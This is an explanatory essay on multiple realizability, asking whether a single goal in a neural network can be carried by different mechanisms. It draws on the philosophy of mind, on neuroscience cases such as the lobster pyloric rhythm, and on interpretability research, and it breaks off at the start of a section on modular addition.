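# Whether one goal can be carried by many different mechanisms in a neural network

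## Goals, mechanisms and the relation between them

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Researchers describe such networks in terms of both goals and mechanisms. A goal is what a system's behaviour is organized to bring about, such as winning a game of chess or getting out of a maze. A mechanism is the set of parts in a network, and their causal interactions, that produces a given behaviour. The relation between goals and mechanisms is an old subject in the philosophy of mind, where Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that one mental state can have many physical bases. It now matters in practice to researchers who hope to identify a network's goal by examining its internals. If each goal had one characteristic mechanism, they could learn to recognize it once and then look for it in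 every network, but if one goal can have many, success with one network may help very little with the next.

Philosophers use the word realizer for the particular mechanism by which a system has a given higher-level state, such as a goal. Multiple realization occurs when one higher-level state has relevantly different realizers. Multiple realizability means only that this is possible. Any two physical things differ somehow, so whether a state is multiply realized depends on the grain, that is, on how finely one sorts states and mechanisms into kinds. The same difficulty arises in describing goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might have the goal of eating that piece, of eating any cheese, or of not being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a general way to choose between such descriptions.

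### What is inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. When the network receives an input, such as a picture of a maze, it combines the input with the weights in a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. The intermediate results are the activations, which change from one input to the next.

A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally, such as "the cheese is to the left". The network may encode a feature in the strength of a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. Often no single activation stands for the feature. To measure the strength of the pattern (1, −1, 2) in three activations, one multiplies each activation by the matching number and adds the results, so activations of 3, 1 and 2 give 3 − 1 + 4 = 6. A circuit is a subset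 of a network's parts and connections said to produce a behaviour, for example the parts that turn "the cheese is to the left" into a step to the left.

Researchers study goals and mechanisms with two basic tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations or weights. If a probe can tell from the activations where the cheese is, then that information is present, though the network may not use it. An intervention is a change made to a network's internal state to see how its behaviour changes. For example, a researcher might overwrite the activations that encode "left" with those that encode "right" and watch which way the agent turns. If it turns right, the encoded direction affects its behaviour.

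### Marr's three levels

The usual way of separating what a system does from how it does it comes from *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of the vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr describes a system at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level describes what the register computes and why. It adds, because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the goods, and expect to pay nothing for an item they buy and then return. The middle level describes the representation and the algorithm, which might be Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of carrying digits. The bottom level describes the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm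 for tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A representation makes some information easy to extract and the rest hard. For example, it is easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten in Arabic numerals but hard in binary. Some algorithms also suit some hardware better than others. But many options remain at every level, so many algorithms can perform the same task, and an algorithm can be physically implemented in many ways.

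The interesting questions about neural networks are whether training produces different algorithms for the same task and whether quite different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm. Few people care whether the same weights run on two brands of chip. At his top level of analysis, Marr uses "goal" to mean the purpose of the computation. In that sense a cash register has a goal, although nothing inside it represents the rules of fair billing.

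### Two agents that reach the cheese

Imagine a mouse-like agent in a maze of 100 squares with a piece of cheese on one of them. At each step the agent observes where it is and where the cheese is, and moves one square.

One version of the agent looks up each move in a stored table, which has an entry for every combination of the agent's square and the cheese's square, or 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. The other version contains a map of the corridors and a slot that holds the cheese's location. It works outward from the cheese, labelling each square with its distance, then steps to a neighbouring square with a lower label.

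Suppose somebody filled in the table by running the planner 9,900 times and copying down its moves. The two agents then have the same policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Nobody could tell them apart by watching their moves in this maze.

Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and this is true of the two agents here. If a corridor is walled off and the wall is added to the planner's map, the planner takes a detour, while the table-driven agent walks into the wall. Psychologists use a related test to separate goals from habits in animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, psychologists count this as evidence that it represents a goal. The table-driven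 agent would pass this test, because its table has an entry for every location of the cheese. To expose its limits, the experimenter needs a change that the table's maker did not foresee. A claim that two agents behave the same therefore applies only to some range of situations.

Do the two agents share a goal? That depends on what it takes to have one.

### Three accounts of having a goal

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, would count both agents as having the goal of reaching the cheese, at least in the modest sense in which such simple systems can have goals. His account starts from the intentional stance, a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants given those beliefs. If this method reliably predicts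 much of a system's behaviour, then on Dennett's view the system really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

The intentional stance gives no predictive power over a lectern, since everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put. This is Dennett's reply to the objection that anything could count as a rational agent, even a lectern whose one desire is to stay where it is. Where the stance does give predictive power, it picks out a real pattern. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares, just as nobody understands an engine without seeing that many different devices can serve as its spark plugs. Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional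 stance*, therefore calls a system that the stance predicts an intentional system "whatever its innards".

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure Dennett's idea numerically. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. To score the mouse for the goal of getting cheese, they consider every level of success a cheese-seeker could have, from hopeless to perfect. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal. They then pick the policy that best predicts what the mouse does, and the score is how much better it predicts than a coin toss. They measure prediction by the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual move. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy scores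 −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0, as does any agent whose moves have no effect on whether it gets the cheese.

This calculation ignores the mouse's internal mechanism. A table with two lines, "cheese left, go left" and "cheese right, go right", gets the full 0.69, and so would an elaborate planner with the same policy. On the predictive account, then, multiple realizability is nearly automatic, because it requires only two mechanisms with the same policy, and such pairs are easy to construct. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them to different parts of the environment. They suggest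 that understanding the algorithms inside a network might one day reduce both problems.

It is only *nearly* automatic because rich behaviour limits which mechanisms can produce it. If the maze also has a second kind of food and a door that may be open or shut, the table grows from 9,900 entries to almost two million, while the planner needs one more slot and one more mark on its map. Dennett thought this sort of growth was a good reason to expect something like a language inside the human brain, but he insisted that this was a separate empirical claim, because a real pattern in behaviour need not come from a matching pattern inside the head.

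Functionalists look inside the system, but they identify a mental state by the job it does there. A state would be the goal of reaching the cheese if it led to movement toward the cheese when combined with information about where the cheese is, and to a detour when combined with news of a blocked corridor. Abel and Ho regard this capacity to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The planner's slot, along with the search that uses it, does most of this job. The table has no part that could combine with news about a corridor, and somebody would have to rewrite the entire table to send that agent after water instead of cheese. Still, if the job is only "produce movement toward the cheese from any square", the table as a whole does it. Whether the table has the goal therefore depends on how much the job is defined to include. Anything that does the job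 counts as a realizer, but one has to investigate whether a given network contains such a thing.

Fodor's account is stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, it holds that to desire something is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation that means that thing. Functional role makes the representation a desire rather than, say, a belief, but there must be a representation to play the role. Fodor's slogan for this requirement was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The reasoning is that to think that Marvin is melancholy, in Fodor's example, is to represent Marvin as melancholy, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without a representation with that content.

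By this standard the planner is a fair candidate for having the goal, provided that its slot represents the cheese's location and its search uses that location as the target. The table-driven agent has at most a tacit goal, which is evident in its behaviour but not represented inside it. The pair is therefore not an example of multiple realization, because only one of them represents the goal. A genuine example would need two systems that both represent the goal by relevantly different means. Such pairs may be common or rare, and we can find out only by examining trained networks. Psychology faced a similar question when Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats find their way with internal maps. The idea met with scorn, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it took decades of evidence from behaviour and the brain to change people's minds.

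Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that most goals can be realized in so many ways that researchers cannot tell pairs of goals apart by this method. That conclusion seems too strong. A network's weights and layout together determine everything it does, so the difference must be somewhere in the weights unless one solution happens to serve for both tasks. The experiment shows only that the difference need not be in a form that a simple probe can detect.

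### The form of a goal and its meaning

Two agents that represent the same goal may represent it in different forms. Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics and argue that goals have both a form (syntax) and a meaning (semantics). The sentences "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex", for example, differ in form but have the same meaning. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, a goal's form is the numbers and its meaning is the preference they encode, an ordering of better and worse ways to behave.

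Suppose that one agent assigns utility 0 to ending up without cheese and 1 to ending up with it, while another assigns 5 and 25. The second scale is the first multiplied by 20, plus 5. A 30% chance of cheese is worth 0.3 on the first scale and 11 on the second, a 40% chance is worth 0.4 and 13, and both agents prefer the 40% chance. They also agree about every other gamble between the two outcomes. The two pairs of numbers therefore represent the same preference, in line with a classical result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it would be a mistake to say that the second agent wants cheese 25 times as much. Rescaling the utilities also leaves the score unchanged in the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, so a mouse that always flees from the cheese also scores 0.69.

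The forms can differ much more than this. One agent might get a reward only at the cheese, and another might also get a small reward for every step closer. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on when such extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Roughly, a step back must take away as much reward as a step forward gave. Otherwise the agent does best by going back and forth to collect the reward repeatedly. If the condition holds, the two agents have different rewards on nearly every square of the maze but the same best route. A probe trained to find the first agent's rewards could easily miss the second's. Abel and Ho compare their distinction to Marr's top and middle levels. The distinction gives the representational account a clear way to allow for multiple realization, as one meaning in several forms, but it leaves open whether an agent with only a table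 of moves has a goal.

### Where realizers can vary, and the reverse question

The claim that the same goal has different mechanisms can mean three things. Different networks may reach the cheese by different algorithms, whether they were trained in two laboratories or in one laboratory from two random starting points. A single network may change its mechanism during training, perhaps from something like a table to something like a planner. Or one trained network may contain several mechanisms that can do the same job, which is called redundancy. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this possibility for the cheese-seeking mouse. A probe that works on one network may therefore fail on another, or on the same network later in training. With redundancy, a researcher can disable a mechanism that was in use and see no change in behaviour, because another produces the same behaviour.

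Dennett's example of a thermostat suggests that one mechanism could also serve different goals. The thermostat's control mechanism turns a boiler on and off, but with other connections it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the mechanism alone does not settle what it is for. Dennett adds that richer connections narrow the choice. If the thermostat could also detect people shivering and buy its own fuel, it would be hard, though never impossible in principle, to find anything other than room temperature for it to control.

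Even with the connections fixed, more than one goal may fit. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the rewarded area from one square to four and examined the best policy for each version. As the area grew, there was less evidence that the policy was directed at all of it. The policy headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and the narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained its moves better than the goal for which it was optimal.

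## The argument that one mental state can have many physical bases

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that mental states are states of the brain. On this view pain is a certain brain process, just as water is H2O, so pain occurs exactly when that process does. If the same were true of goals, each goal would have only one mechanism. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 under another title, Putnam (1975) argued that a mental state is unlikely to have only one physical basis.

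### Putnam and the hungry octopus

Some philosophers had called the sentence "pain is a brain state" nonsense, because people can know that they are in pain without knowing anything about brains. Putnam disagreed. People can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, and yet temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. He regarded the brain-state theory as a meaningful scientific hypothesis that was probably false. His argument, which he worked out mostly for pain and completed with hunger, runs as follows:

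1. If hunger is a particular physical-chemical state of the brain, then every hungry creature must be in that state, and no creature that lacks hunger can be in it. This must hold as a law of nature, for creatures that could exist as well as for those that do.
2. Mammals and octopuses both get hungry.
3. The physical-chemical state that accompanies hunger in a mammal almost certainly differs from the one that accompanies it in an octopus.
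4. Therefore hunger is almost certainly not a physical-chemical state of the brain.
5. The brain-state theory covers every psychological state, so a single failure refutes it.

The logic is sound, so the argument depends on whether the claims about mammals and octopuses are true. Putnam had no measurements of octopus hunger. He conceded that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals are nearly identical although they developed from different kinds of cells. Evolution might also produce the same brain state for hunger in every species, but the brain-state theorist needs this to happen for every psychological state, and Putnam thought that very unlikely.

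The claim that two different animals both get hungry depends on how people identify hunger. Putnam pointed out, for example, that nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to seek drink and to stop once it had drunk enough. Two animals that meet this standard must have at least roughly similar internal organization, but their chemistry can differ because chemistry isn't part of the standard.

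Putnam proposed that a mental state is a functional state, defined by its place in a table of rules. For each internal state and input, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and action. Suppose a creature has two states, A and B. In A, it eats any food it meets and then has a 90% chance of moving to B. In B, it ignores food and has a 20% chance each hour of returning to A. State A is a little like hunger. The table describes what A does but not what it is made of, so a mammal, an octopus or a robot could have it. Putnam admitted that everything fits some such table under some description, and he later argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton. The proposal therefore depends heavily on which descriptions count.

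An obvious way to rescue the brain-state theory was to define "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state. Putnam called this ad hoc and said nobody had to take it seriously, but he did not explain why.

### Fodor's argument from laws

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, supplied an explanation. A special science is any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. Fodor was attacking the view that every special science must eventually reduce to physics, one law at a time. Suppose that psychology contains the law

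S1x → S2x,

which means roughly that all S1 situations bring about S2 situations. To reduce this law to physics, one needs three further laws:

S1x ⇄ Px

S2x ⇄ P*x

Px → P*x.

The first two are bridge laws, which pair each psychological term with a physical term, and the third is a law of physics. Together they yield the psychological law. For example, let S1 be "wants the cheese and learns that the usual corridor is blocked", and let S2 be "takes a detour". The reduction then requires one physical condition, P, that is present in all such agents, whether mice, people or computer programs, and in nothing else.

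Fodor thought that such conditions rarely exist, and he used money as an example. Gresham's law states that when two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic values, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009) cites Germans hoarding gold in the 1920s, when paper money flooded the economy. But people have also paid one another with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed checks. A physical description of every possible payment would be an enormous list joined by "or", and the truth of Gresham's law doesn't depend on whether the items on that list resemble one another physically.

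Fodor therefore replaced the bridge law with a weaker bridge statement:

S1x ⇄ P1x or P2x or … or Pnx.

A similar statement links S2 to its own list, P1*, P2* and so on. Physical laws then connect each P to its matching P*. In a mouse, P1 might be a pattern of firing neurons that leads to P1*, a turn of the body. In a computer, P2 might be a pattern of voltages that leads to P2*, the movement of a figure on the screen. Every detour has a physical explanation, but the explanation for the mouse differs from the one for the computer.

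Fodor denied that the whole list of physical bases for a mental state forms one physical kind. He held that a kind is a class of things that figures in the laws of some science, and that joining two laws with "or" does not make a new law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. It is true that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but Fodor did not believe that this is a law, or that "carbohydrate synthesis or heat" names a kind of thing that science studies. He defined kinds by means of laws, but expected anyone who disagreed about kinds to disagree about laws too, and he admitted that he knew no way out of this circle.

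His account does explain why psychological laws have exceptions even though, he assumed, the basic laws of physics have none. Suppose that P7, one realizer of S1, does not lead to any realizer of S2. An agent might want the cheese and know about the blocked corridor, yet stand still because its processor has overheated. This breaks the psychological law but no physical law. Psychologists could remove such exceptions by treating every realizer as a separate kind of state, but then they could not generalize about the mental state that the realizers share. Similarly, economists who treated money made from each material as a separate kind would have nothing to say about money in general.

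The argument doesn't require mental states to be nonphysical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the difference between types and tokens with the numerals 1 1 2, which contain two types of numeral but three tokens, or individual instances. Fodor accepted that every token is physical. For example, each payment is a physical event, such as a pen moving over a check. He denied only that the type "payment" corresponds to a type in physics. In the same way, each instance of wanting cheese may be a physical event in some brain or chip. Fodor thought that if neuroscientists discovered why several dissimilar neural events all have the same effect on behavior, this would be as good a reason to believe that mental events are physical as the discovery of a single neural type. A researcher could therefore explain completely how a goal works in one network and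 still have no description of the mechanism that applies to another.

Fodor also thought it entirely possible that the nervous system of a single higher organism achieves the same psychological end by many different neural means. He noted that the psychologist Karl Lashley had held this view.

### Kim and the two kinds of jade

Jaegwon Kim argued that if one mental state can have many realizers, which he did not dispute, this is a bigger problem for psychology than for reduction. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) starts from the fact that "jade" is a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green. These samples seem to be excellent evidence that jade is green. Then somebody discovers that every piece was jadeite. The samples are still good evidence that jadeite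 is green, but they were never evidence about nephrite. In philosophers' terms, "jade is green" is not projectible, because green samples of jade do not in general support the expectation that the next sample will be green.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis and there are no contrary cases. Each of these people also belongs to the class of people who have arthritis or lupus. If doctors could generalize over that class, the same records would show that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus.

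A category can support generalizations even when it can be described with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet we can still generalize about emeralds. According to Kim, this is because African and non-African emeralds resemble each other in the respects that determine their properties. Generalizing is a problem only when the things joined by "or" lack that resemblance.

Kim then supposes that one neural state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. It is then a law of nature that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of these three states. Pain always occurs together with the disjunctive property of being in one of the three states, so it is hard to see how pain could be a scientific kind if the disjunctive property is not. This creates a dilemma for Putnam and Fodor. If both are kinds, there is no longer any objection to reducing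 pain to the disjunctive property. If neither is a kind, there can be no science of pain in general, just as there is no science of jade.

Kim thinks that pain is not a single kind. Suppose psychologists have confirmed many times that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. This is true because of how human brains are wired, so Kim sees no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently. He supports this with the principle that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Denying this, he argues, would mean believing that pain has powers physics cannot account for. Since scientists classify things by their causal powers, he concludes that pains with sufficiently different realizers belong to different kinds.

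Kim argues that a separate reduction for each type of structure remains possible. There would be many bridge laws of the form "if a creature has structure T, it is in pain exactly when it is in physical state P", rather than one law for all creatures. Human psychology can be a science because human brains happen to be much alike. Kim admits that the structures might turn out to be narrower than a species and that the basis of a mental state might change during one person's life. He says each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology, though the research might not be worth doing. This would be a serious loss for somebody who wants to find goals by looking inside networks, because each network, and perhaps each stage of its training, would need its own investigation.

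### Fodor's reply and Block's compromise

Fodor replied in 1997 that pain differs from jade. As Block reports the reply, only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, so that list is closed, whereas the list of things that could realize pain is open, because pains in silicon are possible even if there are none. Block doubts that this helps, because if it is risky to generalize over two unlike minerals, it seems even riskier to generalize over a list with no end.

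Fodor had a stronger argument when he pointed to the success of the special sciences, which have found reliable regularities in systems whose physical mechanisms differ widely. But he could not explain this success, and wrote of it, in a passage that Loewer quotes, "I don't even know how to think about why." Loewer reads him as believing that the laws of the special sciences hold over and above those of physics, and finds this view immensely implausible.

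Block has an explanation that does not need such laws. The laws of nature limit the ways to build a thing that performs a complex function, and the more complex the function, the fewer the ways. A teacup can think and talk in a Disney film, for example, but a real one has too little structure to think. Within those limits, natural selection, learning and deliberate design push different systems toward the same functions. Children in each generation, for instance, learn fractions from different lessons and end up with much the same understanding. Similarly, if evolution has made random pain cause anxiety in humans because the connection is useful, there is some reason to expect the same connection in other intelligent creatures that evolved and can feel pain.

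This defense of general psychology weakens the case for multiple realizability, because the constraints that make generalizations reliable also make the realizers more alike. Rosa Cao (2022) makes the same point against Putnam in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. What a state has to do restricts what it can be made of, and neuroscientists now know that brains do far more than Putnam's simple table suggests. She concludes that his prediction about the octopus was less secure than it seemed.

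Block's compromise is that whether we can generalize from one realizer to another depends on the property. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that both cause sleep. Suppose a laboratory finds that many sleep-inducing samples all cause cancer, then learns that they were all secobarbital. It should not expect diazepam to cause cancer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block concedes that Kim is right about properties like this, which are peculiar to one realizer. But he thinks that properties produced by selection, within the limits set by natural law, do carry over. This seems the best answer to Kim, although nobody can yet say in advance which mental properties will carry over.

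### What a shared goal allows one to predict

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example in which describing people by a shared goal is clearly useful. A pedestrian sees a car accident, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict from what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends that the next digit will be another 1. The same prediction would apply to another person who had learned the number in a different way. A description of the pedestrian's neurons and finger muscles would not apply to that person, and no one could tell from it alone that the movements amount to calling for help.

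But other predictions depend on the mechanism. The planner in the cheese maze labels every square with its distance from the cheese and steps toward lower labels. A second planner could have the same map and the same record of where the cheese is, but work forward from its own square, trying routes of up to 20 steps in its map until one reaches the cheese. Even Fodor could say that both planners have the goal, because both represent the cheese's location and use it as a target.

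As long as the cheese is within 20 steps, both planners will go to it, follow it when it moves and take a detour around a new wall. If the cheese is 30 steps away, the first planner will still reach it, but the second will find no route. Scrambling the distance labels will misdirect the first planner but can't affect the second, which has none. An experimenter who had studied only the first planner would correctly predict what the second tries to reach, but would be wrong about its limits and would not find the distance labels they expected to change.

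A shared goal supports predictions about what two systems will do when they are well informed and able to act. It gives much weaker support to predictions about their speed, their typical mistakes or the effects of damage. Predictions about traits that often accompany a goal without being part of it fall in between. Suppose every cheese-seeking agent so far has become cautious after bumping into a wall. The next one may do the same if caution helps any agent get cheese, but not if the caution was a quirk of the mechanism the earlier agents happened to share.

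If taking detours is part of what it means to have a goal, then the safe prediction that a system with a goal will take detours is trivial. Predicting the next digit the pedestrian will dial is not trivial, because it requires knowledge of the emergency number as well as the goal. The further a prediction goes beyond the definition of the goal, the more it needs evidence that the mechanisms that realize the goal are alike in the relevant respect.

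### The objection from grain

This argument assumes that the physical bases really are different. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers had made them seem different by sorting mental states coarsely and brain states finely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, philosophers call any creature "hungry" if it looks for food when it lacks food, but they treat any small difference between species' brain states as making a different state. One could just as well distinguish human hunger from octopus hunger, or group the two brain states together. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if one uses the same level of detail for both, mental states and brain states match across species.

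Whether memory has one physical basis or many depends on how finely that basis is described. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the physical basis of memory is the hippocampus in people and structures called mushroom bodies in bees. At this level of detail, the bases differ. But the philosopher John Bickle points to experiments on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, in which the same chain of chemical signals inside nerve cells helps to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. By altering one protein in the chain, experimenters bred animals that had normal short-term memory but could not form long-term memories. At the level of the signaling chain, the physical basis looks the same across species. Kenneth Aizawa replies that the proteins in the chain, and the genes that code for them, differ between species, so the bases differ again when described in still finer detail.

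Bechtel and Mundale also argued from the way neuroscientists work. Researchers study vision in macaques to understand vision in humans, and they divide the brain into areas using evidence of what animals can see and do. Bechtel and Mundale hold that these methods would not have worked if vision had very different physical bases in different species.

Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, denies that multiple realization would force neuroscientists to map the brain without regard to psychological function or rule out comparisons between species. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, make a similar point with chess. People can play chess with plastic pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. Somebody who did not know the rules could still learn something about them from a plastic set, because the pieces in the front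 row all have the same shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. The coconuts might not offer this clue, but that would not make it less useful to somebody studying the plastic set.

Aizawa's reply succeeds against the argument from scientific practice, because researchers can learn a great deal about a function from one of its realizers even when there are others. But the complaint about mismatched grain still holds. Anyone who claims that two mechanisms are different realizers of one goal must say how finely they are distinguishing both goals and mechanisms, and must not adjust either level of detail to get the answer they want.

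### Corkscrews and relevant differences

Even at a fixed grain, mechanisms count as different realizers only if they differ in the properties by which they do the job. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two corkscrews that differ only in color are not different realizers of a corkscrew, because color plays no part in removing corks. He said the same of two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminum. Both metals are rigid enough, and the tools work in the same way. A corkscrew with two wings that lift the cork by means of gears is a better candidate for a different realizer, since a waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle.

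Shapiro turned this requirement into a dilemma. If two realizers share most of the properties that matter for the job, they are not really different realizers. If they share few or none of those properties, few interesting laws will be true of both, and the reason for treating them as one kind of thing largely disappears. We can say that all mousetraps catch mice, or that both camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects are for seeing, but he called such generalizations "numbingly dull". The second case is close to Kim's worry about jade.

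The dilemma overlooks what Aizawa calls compensatory differences, where a change in one relevant property cancels the effect of a change in another. For example, a wire's electrical resistance is proportional to its length and inversely proportional to its cross-sectional area. If one copper wire is twice as long as another and has twice the cross-sectional area, the two have the same resistance and carry the same current at a given voltage. So things can differ in how they produce a property and still obey the same informative law about it. Whether this is true of goals is an empirical question.

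### Twenty million versions of one circuit

A similar case in biology is the pyloric rhythm, which a small circuit of nerve cells produces to drive movements of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. One group of cells sets the pace, and two others fire after it in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit with a three-cell model. They varied the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of the connections between them, which gave 20,250,000 versions. About a fifth of these produced a rhythm of roughly the right form, and 452,516 (about 2.2%) also passed a stricter comparison with the timing recorded in real animals.

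Prinz and colleagues found that the versions that passed the strict comparison produced nearly indistinguishable rhythms from widely different combinations of cell properties and connection strengths. No single setting determined the rhythm, because its effect depended on the others. A biologist who measured a connection in one animal therefore could not assume that it would have the same strength in another animal with the same rhythm. The simulations show how much the settings could vary while producing nearly the same rhythm, but only measurements can show how much they vary in real animals.

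The same numbers also support Block and Cao. Almost 98% of the versions failed the strict comparison, so even a simple rhythm in three cells rules out most ways of setting up the circuit. The constraints are strong even though hundreds of thousands of versions meet them.

Biologists call this kind of variety degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, several different triplets of DNA letters stand for the same amino acid. They distinguish degeneracy from redundancy in the narrow sense, in which identical elements perform the same function, as when an airplane carries a spare copy of an instrument. In a neural network, redundancy in the broader sense includes both copies of a mechanism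 and different mechanisms that perform the same function, and either can hide the effect of disabling the first mechanism. But a researcher who knows what the first mechanism looks like will find a copy more easily than a different mechanism.

Whether the 452,516 versions are different realizers of the rhythm depends on how much detail the description of the mechanism includes. All of them consist of three cells that play the same three roles. Many of the versions have the same mechanism if it is described as a pacemaker that holds back two other cells, which then recover one after the other, but no two do if the description includes the exact settings of every cell and connection. The simulations do not show which description to use.

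### When two mechanisms count as different realizers

Shapiro and Thomas Polger proposed criteria in 2012 that help with such cases. Their idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that two things must be "differently the same". One science has to classify them together, and the science that studies their realizers has to classify them as different. Two more conditions make this demanding:

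- The features that lead the second science to separate them must be among the features that lead the first science to group them together.
- The relevant difference between the realizers must be greater than any difference that the first science already recognizes between the two things.

Two eyes might be alike except for the light-sensitive chemicals in their cone cells. If their shared function is "seeing color," they do the same thing in the same way. On a closer look, they respond to different ranges of light, so what they do also differs slightly. They don't do the same thing in different ways at either level of detail.

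In a more dramatic case, experimenters redirected the nerve fibers from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. This looks like one ability with two very different realizers. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, skeptics point out that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The abilities were therefore less similar, and the realizers less different, than they first appeared. Shapiro and Polger conclude that multiple realization is relatively rare.

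The lobster circuit meets these criteria better. Its connection strengths help produce the rhythm, and they vary widely among versions whose rhythms hardly differ. But because the strengths lie on a continuous scale, they give no reason to sort the versions into different kinds. There would be a reason if, for example, cutting a certain connection stopped the rhythm in one group of versions but not in another.

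For goals, these considerations suggest a test with four questions:

1. **Is the goal the same?** State which account of goals is in use and over what range of situations the two systems are supposed to share the goal.
2. **Do the mechanisms differ at a grain chosen in advance?** Describe both of them in the same terms, for instance as the steps of an algorithm.
3. **Does the difference matter to how the goal has its effects?** Change the part in question in each system and see whether the pursuit of the goal changes.
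4. **Is the difference in mechanism more than a difference in the goal, or in how well the systems pursue it?** If each difference inside merely produces a matching difference in what the systems seek or achieve, they are two mechanisms for two different things.

The two planners in the maze pass as a pair, provided that the cheese is always within 20 steps. Both represent the cheese's location as a target and reach the cheese within that range, but their algorithms differ, and scrambled distance labels mislead only one of them. The table-driven agent and the first planner pass as a pair only if predictable behavior is enough for having a goal and the maze's walls never move.

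Two copies of the same planner running on different brands of chip fail the second question because their algorithms are identical. Two neural networks that differ only in how their units are numbered fail it too. Their lists of weights might look completely different, but each unit has the same connections and performs the same computation in both networks.

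## Whether separately trained networks learn the same mechanism

Researchers can train hundreds of neural networks on one task, each from different random starting weights, and examine every one. According to the universality hypothesis, they will find similar features and circuits each time. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In the strong form, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, the networks share underlying principles, but each applies them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

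Much of the detailed evidence comes from modular addition, where sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock have modulus 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The task is so small that researchers can test a network on every possible input, and often work out in detail how it finds the answer.

### Two ways to add on a clock

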